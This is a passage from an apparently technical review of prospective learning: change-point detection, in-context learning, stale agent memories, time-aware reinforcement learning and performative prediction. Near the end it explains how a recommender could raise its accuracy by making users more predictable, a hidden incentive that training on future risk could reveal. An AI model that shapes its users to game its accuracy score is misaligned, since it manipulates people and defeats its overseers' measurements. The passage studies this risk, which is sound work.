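*Change-point detection* looks for the moment when the source of the data changed. One classic method, CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. For the lamp, each day the agent is wrong could add a point and each day it is right could remove one, with the score never falling below zero. With an alarm at two points, the agent detects a rewiring after 2.3 days on average but has a false alarm about every 110 days. With an alarm at three points, detection takes 3.6 days on average, and false alarms come only about every 1,020 days. With either threshold, the agent is tracking changes after they happen. The method also requires that the change affect something the agent can observe. To detect a change in labels, the agent usually has to wait for new labels.

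A Bayesian detector keeps a probability for every possible date of the change. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small transformers to do this from examples in a prompt. Each prompt contained 30 inputs with their labels. One linear rule produced the early labels, and another took over at a random point in the middle. If $m_k$ is the best prediction from the data since step $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the probability that the switch happened at step $k$, the ideal prediction is the weighted average

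$$\hat y_t = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\, m_k(t)$$

The trained transformers closely matched this average, and Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer can approximate it as closely as desired. In their construction, the number of attention heads (the parts that look up earlier items in the prompt) grows with the number of possible switching dates, and one head is enough if the date is known.

Some of the models received the exact date of the switch in advance. They made smaller errors before the switch because their predictions didn't have to allow for an early change. Their error still jumped at the switch, since the date didn't reveal the new rule. In a variant of the task where the new rule was roughly the opposite of the old one, a model given the date matched an ideal method that reverses the old rule and then corrects it as new examples arrive. Anticipating a new rule therefore requires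 a link between the old and new rules as well as a date.

Dates can also be useful outside such experiments. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of known changes, which improved its forecasts of infectious disease, and of market volatility around US central bank announcements, without retraining. The bank publishes its meeting dates, so nobody had to learn this schedule from data.

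### Reading the context from unlabelled inputs

An agent can sometimes identify its context before any labels arrive. Under normal wiring, the lamp is lit on 70% of days with a worn bearing and 30% of days with a sound one. Reversed wiring swaps these figures. The agent can therefore infer the wiring from how often the lamp and the bearing agree, without knowing whether the pump failed. After 11 days, the majority of days indicates the right wiring 92% of the time, and predicting from the lamp using the inferred wiring gives an error of about 0.16. On average, about five days without a known outcome provide as much evidence as one day with a known outcome.

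This would not work if the lamp were the only input, because the lamp is lit on half of all days under either wiring. Unlabelled inputs help only if their distribution depends on the context.

*Adaptive risk minimisation* trains a model to use such clues. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, illustrate it with handwriting. One person's "a" can look exactly like another's "2", so no fixed rule can read both correctly. The method has a prediction model $g$ with weights $\theta$ and an adaptation model $h$ with weights $\phi$. The adaptation model looks at $K$ unlabelled inputs from one user and produces adjusted weights $\theta'$. Training minimises the error after this adjustment:

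$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi} E\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\bigl(g(x_k; \theta'),\, y_k\bigr)\right], \qquad \theta' = h(\theta, x_1, \dots, x_K; \phi)$$

During training, the method uses labels to score the adjusted model, but never to make the adjustment. In one example, a model given only two of a user's characters misclassified an "a" as a "2". Given 50 characters, including examples of both, it classified the letter correctly. Across image tasks with shifts between groups, the method's accuracy was 1 to 4% higher than that of earlier methods.

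Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help if the inputs carry no information about how labels depend on them. They also expect it to work best when new users come from the same population as the training users. The method identifies the current user but cannot predict the next one, because training picks each group at random.

With in-context learning, a transformer reads the earlier examples along with the new case and adjusts its answer, without a separate adaptation model or any change to its weights. Gupta and colleagues train a network to predict each label from the current input and the earlier unlabelled inputs from the same environment. They argue that averaging over past inputs can obscure the one example that matters, whereas a transformer can look it up.

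They prove that with no earlier inputs, the ideal version of this learner behaves like ERM on the pooled data. As it receives more inputs from a training environment, its loss approaches that of a predictor that knows the environment. For the pump, with an even mixture of wirings in training, the error would fall from 0.25 towards 0.10. The theorem assumes that the inputs eventually identify whatever matters about the environment.

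Gupta and colleagues also consider new environments in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. They prove that the best predictions are possible if the new environment is more similar to one of the training environments than to any of them with the two labels swapped. This condition is also necessary in practice, because swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" doesn't change the unlabelled inputs.

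Studies of small transformers suggest how fixed weights can do this. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained models to decide which of two distributions had produced the data in a prompt. The models approximated the likelihood ratio, which equals nine in the pump example. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a circuit in which early layers combine evidence from the prompt into a vector that represents the current task, and later layers use this vector to process the new input.

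### Why quick learners may still not forecast

Meta-learning, which prepares a system to learn new tasks quickly, assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones and usually treats them as independent draws from some distribution $Q$. If $\tau_n$ is the $n$-th task, this means

$$P(\tau_{n+1} \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_n) = Q(\tau_{n+1})$$

Past tasks then help a learner estimate which tasks are common, but their order does not help it predict which comes next. De Silva and colleagues (2024) conclude that a learner built on this assumption cannot prospect.

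In the earlier example of two noise-free opposite tasks that alternate every 20 steps, a tracker that receives each label only after predicting it is wrong 5% of the time. A meta-learner that is told when a new task starts, but treats both tasks as equally likely, guesses on the first step of each block and is wrong 2.5% of the time. A learner that is told that the tasks alternate makes no mistakes. The differences are small because one label is enough to identify the task. They grow when labels arrive late or blocks are short.

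The failure comes from treating the tasks as independent, not from learning to learn itself. If training preserves the order of the tasks and the system is trained to predict the next one, it can learn the order too.

### What a learner has to keep

An agent can identify an old context quickly only if it still has a rule for that context. Suppose a single weight should be 1 under normal wiring and −1 under reversed wiring, and each training step halves its distance from the current target. After every rewiring, the weight takes five steps to get within 0.1 of the new target, however often it has reached that target before. Learning the new value erases the old one, which is called *forgetting*. An agent that stores both values only has to work out which one applies.

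A network that can predict its training labels from a misleading cue may also learn little about a more stable cue that it will need later. *Learning Diverse Representations for Fast Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Pace, Russo and Shanahan, 2020) addresses this by training several networks on the same coloured digits and penalising overlap in what they learn. In the training data, colour agreed with the label 85% of the time and the digit's shape 75% of the time. In the new data, only shape was useful.

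With 500 labelled examples from the new distribution, a simple classifier on top of two such networks reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 56.8% on top of an ordinary ERM network. The best possible accuracy was 75%. Two networks suited a problem with two cues, and accuracy fell to 65.2% with five. The researchers used another 500 labelled examples from the new distribution to tune their methods, so adaptation took more data than the first 500 examples.

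A learner must also stay able to learn. A network that trains for a long time on changing data may learn new tasks more and more slowly, an effect called *loss of plasticity*. Some of its units can stop responding to any input, and training then no longer adjusts them. Weights that have grown large take more updates to reverse. Protecting old weights reduces forgetting but leaves fewer weights free to change, so it can worsen the loss of plasticity.

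Weight updates during use face both problems. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) updates a language model on unlabelled text from the field people are using it in, such as a specialised subject. This improves performance in that field if the text is informative about the task. The method is a form of tracking, and the paper leaves for future work how to keep adapting across several fields without overfitting to one.

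In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause forgetting or loss of plasticity in them. But an agent with limited space in its prompt has to decide what experience to keep without knowing which conditions will return. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that old experience may be obsolete or misleading after a change, and may become useful again when the old conditions return. *When Context Sticks* (2026) studies the effect of outdated context by giving small transformers misleading examples first and counting how many correct ones they need to recover.

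### A proposed list of capacities

The Future Learning Collective proposed in 2022 that prospective learning requires four capacities:

- continual learning, which retains the parts of the past that are likely to matter later
- constraints, including built-in biases, which favour solutions that will apply to future problems
- curiosity, which leads an agent to gather information before it needs it
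- causal estimation, which tells the agent what its actions will bring about, even in combinations it has never tried

The evidence in the paper comes mainly from animals. Western scrub-jays, for example, stop storing food in places where it spoils or other birds steal it. Crows and their relatives collect materials to make tools that solve new problems. Bonobos and orangutans make tools and carry them for later use.

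These examples suggest that the capacities are useful, but not that an agent needs all four or that the list is complete. A jay may avoid a bad hiding place simply because it lost food there before. The Collective notes that cognitive scientists had not yet done careful experiments on these capacities as a whole. One could test the list by removing each capacity from an artificial agent in turn and measuring what the agent can no longer predict.

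The later theory supports only part of the list. It supports the need for constraints, because without them an agent can't choose between two futures with the same past. But an agent can handle some predictable changes, such as the canteen's weekly cycle, without curiosity or causal knowledge. The list also leaves out time as an input, which is central to the 2024 theory, and has no separate entry for recognising the current context. The list is best read as a hypothesis about animals and agents that act in unfamiliar surroundings.

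### The 2024 test of language models

De Silva and colleagues tested whether language models could continue sequences of zeros and ones. They used Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, both small and old by current standards. Each prompt described the kind of process in English and gave between 1 and 100 outcomes. The model then had to produce the most likely next 20 outcomes. The processes were independent draws, draws whose probabilities alternated between odd and even steps, and a two-state Markov chain. Each score was an average over 100 sequences.

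The paper shows the scores only as curves. Neither model improved as it saw more outcomes, and neither reached the Bayes risk even on independent draws. The main text describes this as a failure to learn prospectively, but the appendix says the experiments "do not definitively answer" the question. When the researchers asked models simply to generate ones with probability 0.75, the probability the models gave to a one ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5.

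Part of the poor result may come from the form of the task. If each outcome is 1 with probability 0.2, the best forecast is twenty zeros, which has an expected error of 0.2. A model that instead writes a typical-looking sequence, in which a fifth of the entries are ones, has an expected error of 0.32. The Markov chain is also hard to forecast. If it stays in the same state with probability 0.1, as in the earlier example, even the best possible forecaster gets 40% of the next 20 steps wrong on average.

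A year later, a different test gave a much better result. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on sequences from 234 hidden Markov models. Each prompt contained 4 to 2,048 observations, and the model had to predict the next one. When the process was not too random and the influence of its current state faded quickly, accuracy approached that of an ideal method that knew the true probabilities. The language models also learned faster and more reliably than standard methods for fitting hidden Markov models.

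To predict well, the models had to use the pattern in which states follow one another, so they were anticipating one step ahead. However, when a process's state has only a brief influence, the last few observations contain almost everything useful. The models took longer to learn slowly changing processes. The two studies are compatible because a model can learn to predict the next step from a long record and still fail to write out the next 20 steps from a short one.

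More data does not always help current models either. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark for long prompts, includes tasks whose patterns become clearer as the prompt grows. *LEAPS* reports that performance on these tasks sometimes improves at moderate lengths but declines at long ones.

### When reliable tools or rewards change without notice

People can adapt to a simple reversal almost at once. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), 32 people chose between two options, one that was always rewarded and one that never was. The rewards swapped from time to time. People typically made a single mistake and then recovered, changing their choice after 96% of unrewarded trials. Three macaques changed theirs after 71% of unrewarded trials and took several trials to adjust.

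Language models often stick to old behaviour for longer after a change. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. More of their mistakes came from sticking to an old rule than from other causes. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on records of human behaviour, on a choice between two options that were rewarded 80% and 20% of the time. The reward rates swapped after 50 trials, and in some runs Centaur didn't adapt at all.

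An agent can start to persist with one choice before its environment changes. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek two options that produced rewards equally often. The models nearly always tried the option labelled X first, and an early reward made them stay with it. With one setting, Gemini chose X 61% of the time on average, but the standard deviation was 44 percentage points because most runs heavily favoured one option. People chose X 49% of the time, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Because the options were equally good, this habit didn't reduce the models' rewards, but it would delay their response to a change.

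In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested newer models as agents that could call software tools. For each scheduling task, the agents had three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which was reliable at a time. Over 90 turns, the reliable group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65. The agents were not told when it changed, but a call to an unreliable tool failed.

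Ye's main score is the share of calls to the reliable group in each period after a possible change, multiplied across periods. An agent that always calls the reliable group and one other has a share of 0.5 in each period, so it scores 0.25 after two changes even though it completes every task. The table therefore also shows how many turns the agents completed after the reliable group changed to one that had never been reliable. The last column shows scores when agents were also told to reuse the tool that last worked and switch after a failure.

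| Model | Score, usual prompt | Turns completed with a newly reliable group, usual prompt | Score, extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 87% | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 66% | 0.74 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 0.13 | 60% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 39% | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 scored low mainly because it called several groups at once, which was wasteful but safe. DeepSeek tended to commit to one group early and stay with it, which worked well only when that group remained reliable. The extra instruction helped both models greatly, so they could follow the feedback but did not do so by default. It hardly helped the other two models.

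The descriptions of the tools also mattered. In a related test, GPT-5.5 called all five groups of storage tools when the text described them as parts of one service, but only about one group when it described them as rivals. Agents evidently make assumptions about how contexts are related, and small changes in wording can alter those assumptions.

Ye's test measures how well an agent tracks changes. The agent sees too few changes to learn a schedule, so even an ideal agent would need a failed call or some redundant calls to discover each one.

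### Memories that go out of date

Agents increasingly keep notes between sessions so that they don't have to solve the same problem twice. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that repays a friend and stores the account that belongs to the friend's phone number. The note is correct when the assistant writes it. If the number later passes to someone else, the note still matches the next request to pay the friend, so the assistant sends the money to a stranger.

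To measure such errors, Ren and Zhang had agents repeat tasks in simulated apps over six sessions and changed the underlying data after the third, except in a control condition. The agents ran on models with 27 and 35 billion weights. On 700 tasks, agents with ordinary memory succeeded 83.4% of the time before the change but only 18.4% afterwards. Agents without memory succeeded 68.9% of the time after the change, so using old notes was much worse than starting again. Agents with ordinary memory also took 143 actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, while agents without memory took one.

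Their remedy stores the facts behind each answer and checks them before using the answer again. With these checks, success fell only from 80.7% to 70.6%. If $p$ is the probability that a note is still valid, checking is cheaper than solving the task afresh when

$$C_{\text{check}} < p\,(C_{\text{solve}} - C_{\text{reuse}})$$

where each $C$ is the cost of that step. If solving takes ten calls, reusing a note takes one and checking takes two, the check is worthwhile whenever the note has more than a 22% chance of being valid. In the experiment, the checked memory cost 25.7% less per success than working without memory.

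A check can still miss a change. For example, the system may store only the top three items of a ranking to save effort. If an item from further down jumps to first place, the stored facts still look correct, so the agent gives the old answer.

Ren and Zhang also compared checking with expiry dates, which make an agent discard each note after a fixed time. In sessions with several changes at random times, a version of their system that repairs notes after a failed check had a success rate of 89.1%, 19 percentage points higher than memories with expiry dates, and cost 40–48% less. An expiry date is a crude forecast of when the world will change, so it works poorly when changes are random. If the phone directory changed every Monday, an agent could safely use notes that expired on Sunday night without checking them.

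An agent that deletes old notes and keeps only the latest state can lose a rule that still applies to an older version of the software or to another organisation. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on chains of tasks in which software, workflows or a user's preferences change from one version to the next. In one chain, the agent always has to publish the same web page, but the required location, permissions and procedure change. Agents averaged 39.6% accuracy across the benchmark. Xu and colleagues then added a record of each update, including the old state and the reason for the change. This improved accuracy by only 1.5% on average, so lost history explains at most a small part of the difficulty.

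Notes can also be wrong from the start. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that agents in unfamiliar games tried less varied strategies than people did and could settle on a definite rule from incomplete evidence. It suggests linking each rule to the observations behind it, so that the agent can revise the rule later. The agent in *EvoBelief* (2026) goes further and tests its own rules with experiments. In one game it first concluded that holding a blue key was enough to open a door, then found a case where this failed and replaced the rule with one that took the door's state into account. When the game's hidden rules changed, it did better than a comparison agent only after it had confirmed a new rule.

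Such experiments take time and effort, so the agent has to decide when they are worthwhile. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared agents that learned from earlier tasks in their prompts with agents that updated their weights. On software tasks, the agents that learned in context looked up less code as they gained experience. This saves work while the code stays the same, but those lookups are also how an agent would discover a change. The paper recommends that agents reuse what they know while continuing to explore and verify. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests this choice directly, with models that include GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rules drift, the agent gets no feedback on its scored answers, and it decides how many test cases to use to check whether its old rules still hold. Other conditions reveal the feedback or force the agent to run tests, which helps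 distinguish an agent that can't learn the new rule from one that never checked the old one.

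## Acting before a change arrives

A forecaster usually finds out the right answer whatever it predicted, but an agent that acts sees only the result of what it did. A shop that never stocks umbrellas doesn't find out how many it could have sold. Trying something new takes time or money, and each choice affects the situation the agent will be in when the next change comes. Its choices may also alter the change itself.

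*Reinforcement learning* is the study of agents that learn from the results of their actions. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_{t+1}$. It looks for a policy that earns the largest discounted total:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Most methods assume a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time.

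### Leaving a patch that still pays

De Silva studies anticipation in a simulated search for food. An agent lives on a track of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with food patches at cell 1 (patch A) and cell 5 (patch B). At each step it stays put or moves one cell. Only one patch is active at a time, and the active patch switches every 10 steps. The active patch gives a reward of 1 at first and then a little less at each step. The agent sees only the food in its own cell, and it has one continuous life with no resets.

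Suppose each payment is 80% of the one before, and the steps of each active period are numbered from 0 to 9. Once the agent has settled into a routine, it collects the following amounts.

| Strategy | Food per 10 steps |
|---|---|
| Leave once the patch has stopped paying | 1.51 |
| Stay at one patch forever | 2.23 |
| Leave after step 7 | 3.16 |
| Leave after step 6 | 3.95 |

The best agent leaves after step 6, although its patch would still have yielded 0.21, 0.17 and 0.13. It spends the last three steps crossing the empty cells between the patches and reaches the other patch just as it starts to yield 1. Staying one step longer would gain it 0.21 but miss the reward of 1, while leaving one step earlier would lose it 0.26 and bring it to the other patch while that was still empty.

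The best departure time is the same for any rate of decay, provided the agent doesn't discount future rewards too heavily. The reward of 1 comes three steps later than the reward of 0.21, so an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ should leave only if $\gamma^3$ is above 0.21, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.59.

Tracking does worst in this example. An agent that waits for its patch to stop paying spends the best steps of every period on the road, and would collect more if it never moved. (With slower decay, tracking does better than staying put.)

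### A value function that knows the time

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate $Q(s, a)$, the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. In an MDP this function satisfies the *Bellman equation*, where $s'$ is the next state:

$$Q(s, a) = E\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\bigr]$$

*Fitted Q-iteration* starts with a rough guess for $Q$, computes the right-hand side for every recorded step, fits a new function to the results and repeats. The agent then takes the action with the highest value.

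This can't work in the foraging task if the state is only the cell. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in cell 1 on step 5 is worth 0.26 more than leaving, but on step 6 it is worth 0.52 less. A function that doesn't take time as an input has to give the same answer on both steps. A fixed choice for each cell can't produce a round trip either, because the agent would have to cross cell 3 in both directions. Under the best such rule, the agent stays at one patch and collects 56% of what the best agent does.

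The remedy is again to add a time embedding to the inputs, which gives $Q(s, a, t)$. De Silva trained both versions on 50,000 steps. The agent without time then sat in cell 1 for all of the 100 steps shown, while the time-aware one left, travelled and arrived on the best schedule. (The printed formula for training the time-aware agent values the next cell at time $t$ instead of $t+1$. An agent trained that way would treat the clock as stopped and would not leave early, so this is probably a misprint.)

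An agent without a clock can also time its moves by remembering recent rewards or actions. The rewards shrink in a fixed way, so an agent that remembers its last reward and its last move can leave when the reward falls to 0.26 and keep walking until it reaches food. An agent that remembers its recent actions can count how long it has stayed. In an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, the agents saw their last 20 actions, which covered a full cycle. One version without a clock learned to move between the patches but left a few steps too early, while the version with a clock was close to optimal.

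### Planning with two regressors

*Prospective learning with control* replaces the Bellman equation with two ordinary regression models. One predicts the reward in any cell at any time, including cells the agent didn't visit. The other predicts the discounted total of later rewards and is trained on the totals the agent later collected. Both take the cell and a time embedding as inputs.

At each step the agent does the following.

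1. It updates both models on all its past data.
2. It lists every sequence of six actions, of which there are $3^6 = 729$.
3. It works out which cells each sequence would visit and adds up the predicted payments.
4. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again at the next step.

If $\hat r$ is the predicted payment and $\hat G$ the predicted later total, a sequence's score is

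$$\sum_{k=1}^{6} \gamma^{k-1}\, \hat r(s_{t+k},\, t+k) \;+\; \gamma^6\, \hat G(s_{t+6},\, t+6)$$

De Silva measures regret as the share of the best agent's food that a learner fails to collect. The planner's regret was close to zero after about 100 steps. Three standard reinforcement learning methods needed between 1,000 and 100,000 steps with the same time embedding and never reached the best policy without it.

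In an ablation, De Silva removed each model in turn. The planner did nearly as well with only the model that predicts rewards, but learned poorly with only the model that predicts later totals. After step 6, an agent that leaves at once can expect rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.8 and 0.64 over the next six steps, while one that stays can expect 0.21, 0.17, 0.13 and then nothing. These rewards all fall within the planning horizon, so predicting them accurately is enough to make the right choice. An agent that looked only three steps ahead would stay, unless it used the second model to estimate the rewards after that. The second model is also less useful early in training, because it learns from the totals collected by a mostly random agent, which are much lower than a good agent could collect.

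A related learner has been proven to eventually approach the best possible risk, but the theorem's conditions don't seem to fit this task. One condition requires the difference between a policy's discounted loss from the agent's first step and its discounted loss from the current step onwards to shrink to zero. With a fixed discount, it doesn't, because even the best policy has a lower expected discounted loss at the start of an active period than in the middle of one.

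### How much the comparison proves

The size of the planner's lead depends partly on how steps are counted. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* describes 200 steps of random movement before the planner takes over, and then about 20 more until it converges. If the total is 220 steps, the planner was roughly 5 to 450 times as fast as its rivals. One rival, proximal policy optimisation, updates its policy only every 512 steps, so it could not have matched the planner's speed. In the main comparison, the planner and fitted Q-iteration used tree-based models, while the other two rivals used neural networks. With a neural network, the planner needed at least four times as much data.

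A more important difference is that the planner was programmed with the effect of each action on its position along the track, while the other agents had to learn this from experience. The planner only had to learn the reward for each of the 140 combinations of 7 cells and 20 phases of the cycle. Only 20 of these rewards are above zero. In 200 random steps, an agent visits each combination 1.4 times on average.

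When the state includes the phase, the task is an ordinary MDP with 140 states, and anyone who knows the rewards can solve it exactly with the Bellman equation. A fair comparison would be with a reinforcement learning planner that has the same clock and knowledge of movement, but neither the thesis nor the paper includes one. De Silva acknowledges that the planning step is "structurally identical to model predictive control", a standard engineering method, and that unknown movement rules would require a learned model whose errors build up over a six-step plan. The results therefore show that planning with a known model greatly reduces the experience needed, but not that regression is better than the Bellman equation.

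The idea of adding the phase is old. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) traces the study of MDPs with periodic rules to 1965, and notes that an agent in such a world can do as well with a periodic policy as with any other. In the essay *Prospective Learning: Anticipating a Changing Future*, Konrad Kording concedes more generally that one can rewrite a changing world as a fixed one with a larger state, but argues that it is still useful to think about fast and slow changes separately.

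Aniket and Chattopadhyay (2022) proved a regret bound for an agent that knows the period in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP*. The bound grows in proportion to the period and to $\sqrt{T \log T}$ over $T$ steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Bounds for arbitrary change depend instead on the total amount of change. In a periodic world that total grows in proportion to time, so these bounds allow the average regret to stay constant. But the periodic bound is so loose that it would guarantee nothing for hundreds of billions of steps in the foraging task.

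Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, likewise use the phase instead of a plain step counter, which never repeats, and ask whether to train one policy for all phases or a separate one for each. A single policy that sees the phase can do anything a set of specialists can, so any difference must come from training. Specialists may find their narrower jobs easier to learn, but each gets only part of the data and may ignore what happens after its phase ends. In the foraging task, a specialist for patch A's periods would have no reason to leave A early, because the reward for leaving comes in the next period. A pair of such specialists would behave like the agent that waits for its patch to run dry. Loussouarn and colleagues conclude that specialists do better in a phase when

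$$(1-\lambda)\,G > \lambda K$$

where $\lambda$ is the (discounted) share of the phase in which the starting position still matters, $K$ is what specialists lose in that part, and $G$ is what they gain in the rest. Long phases therefore favour specialists.

### Forecasting the next environment

The foraging agent has a schedule to learn. Other researchers have built agents for worlds that drift without a known cycle.

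Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecast a policy's future performance without modelling the environment. Their method, Prognosticator, reweights the rewards recorded in each past episode to estimate how a candidate policy would have done. For example, if the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.9, the method multiplies that action's reward by 1.8. It then fits a curve to these estimates, extends the curve to forecast future performance and adjusts the policy to raise that forecast.

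Suppose one policy would have scored 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56 in the last three episodes and another 0.40, 0.46 and 0.52. The first was better every time, but straight lines fitted to the scores predict 0.54 for the first policy in the next episode and 0.58 for the second. Each forecast is a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3 from oldest to newest. Because the earliest score has a negative weight, lowering it raises the forecast by making the upward trend steeper. Methods that average past scores, or give more weight to recent ones, never use negative weights and so can't extend a trend.

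Chandak and colleagues tested two versions of their method on simulated product recommendation, a moving target and insulin dosing. When the environment changed, the version designed for noisy estimates had lower regret on all three tasks than an agent that fine-tuned on new data and one that gave all past data equal weight. The simpler version lost its advantage on insulin dosing, where the estimates were especially noisy. Each method's result came from the best of 2,000 combinations of settings, which nobody could pick in advance in real use. The method also assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent's actions don't cause the change.

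A second approach is to forecast the environment itself. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes each episode's environment by a parameter, which the agent observes with some noise when the episode ends. The agent predicts the next value from recent ones and trains a policy in a model of the predicted environment. The method helps only if the parameter captures everything that changes.

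*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) combines a forecast with evidence from the agent's own actions. In its tests, a hidden error shifts the agent's position readings by a fixed amount throughout each episode, as when a robot's joints lose their calibration. A pretrained forecasting model predicts each episode's shift from past ones. As the agent moves, a second model lists the positions that fit the results. For example, if the agent goes three steps north and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. The agent then combines these possible positions with the forecast. With shifts taken from real time series, the method consistently outperformed its competitors. The rules of movement and reward stayed the same in these tests, so the agent only had to correct its readings.

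Forecasts can also make an agent more cautious. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a method that infers hidden driving conditions, predicts how they will develop and limits the agent's behaviour in advance. The method substantially reduced collisions, even when conditions changed more strongly or more weakly than in training. A companion work, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), compares how fast conditions are forecast to change with how fast the agent can adapt, and restricts the agent's actions when it would fall behind. An agent can benefit from such a forecast even if it doesn't know the right response to the change, as long as it has a safe fallback.

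### Why exploration can't stop

An agent in a fixed world can explore for a while and then use what it has learned, but if the world is changing, it may miss changes in the places it no longer visits. Chandak and colleagues therefore reward their agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. They found the amount hard to set, since too much randomness slows adaptation and too little makes the performance estimates unreliable.

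If new food appeared at cell 6 in the foraging task, the best agent would never see it, because it turns back at cell 5 in every cycle. The agent would lose the least food by stepping into cell 6 on step 5 of patch B's period and returning on step 6. This loses 0.33, or 8% of the food from one period. Looking is worthwhile if the chance of finding new food, multiplied by the food's value before it disappears, is greater than 0.33. The agent therefore needs to forecast how often new food appears, which it can't do without looking.

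*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) studies the same difficulty in systems whose parts can change. A change may have no effect on what the agent sees under its current policy but become important when the agent gets a new task. Passive monitoring can't detect such a change, however much data it collects, so the agent has to run targeted tests before the new task arrives.

After the random phase in the main foraging experiments, the planner always took the action it ranked highest. This has no downside when the schedule never changes. Neither the thesis nor the paper includes a test of what happens if the schedule changes.

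### When the agent causes the change

Food appears on the same schedule wherever the foraging agent goes. In many real settings the agent's output affects the outcome. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the data it is about. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from using a model with weights $\theta$, the model's *performative risk* is

$$E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(\theta; z)\bigr]$$

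Changing $\theta$ now changes both the predictions and the data on which they are scored.

Suppose a screen in the canteen shows a forecast of the day's visitors, and some people avoid crowds. If the forecast is $q$, then $100 - q/2$ people come. A forecaster that always repeats the last count starts at 100 and sees 50 people, then forecasts 50 and sees 75. Its forecasts gradually approach 67, the only forecast that matches the resulting count. A forecaster given this formula could display 67 on the first day. With a stronger reaction, such as $150 - 1.5q$, repeating the last count would produce ever larger swings around the accurate forecast of 60.

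A forecast can also be accurate because the forecaster has changed the people whose behavior it predicts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of a recommender judged by how well it predicts users' clicks, which could improve either by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. The paper calls a shift that an algorithm causes in its own data *auto-induced*, and demonstrates one in a simulation where a recommender changed the mix of its users.

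A recommender could become much more accurate by making its users more predictable. Suppose it correctly predicts 60% of clicks by users with varied tastes and 90% of clicks by users with fixed habits, and all its users start with varied tastes. It can show two kinds of content, and its predictions are equally accurate for both. The first kind leaves users unchanged, while the second gives 1% of the remaining varied users fixed habits each day. After 100 days of the second kind, 63% of users have fixed habits and accuracy has risen to 79%, although the recommender has learned nothing new. Scoring the recommender on accuracy over the whole future therefore rewards it for showing the second kind, while scoring it only on today's accuracy does not.

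The 2020 paper calls an incentive *hidden* when a learner behaves as if it didn't exist, and warns that a change in the training method can reveal it. Training on prospective risk, which adds up future prediction errors, could reveal such an incentive if the learner also controls what its users see. Developers could remove the benefit of influencing users by measuring accuracy on a separate group that the recommender can't influence, but they would then no longer measure how well it predicts the users it has already changed.

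### What animals show

Animals often leave a food patch before it is empty, and a simpler rule than the foraging agent's foresight can produce this behaviour. According to the marginal value theorem, a standard result in foraging theory, an animal should leave a shrinking patch when its intake there falls to its long-run average. Following this rule requires no clock or forecast of when food will appear elsewhere. In the foraging task, an agent that followed it and waited at empty patches would leave after step 4, arrive two steps early, and collect 3.36 per period, or 85% of the best agent's food.

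An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the food shrink more slowly than usual on a single visit. An animal that follows its intake would stay longer, while one that follows the schedule would leave at the usual time. Rats fed at the same hour every day do become active before the meal arrives, which is better evidence of a learned expectation. (The rat in Kording's essay, which heads for underground water before a drought, is imaginary.)

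In the reversal learning experiment described earlier, people tracked changes very quickly, usually switching after one unrewarded trial. To show anticipation, they would have to switch before that trial, which is possible only if the reversals follow a pattern.

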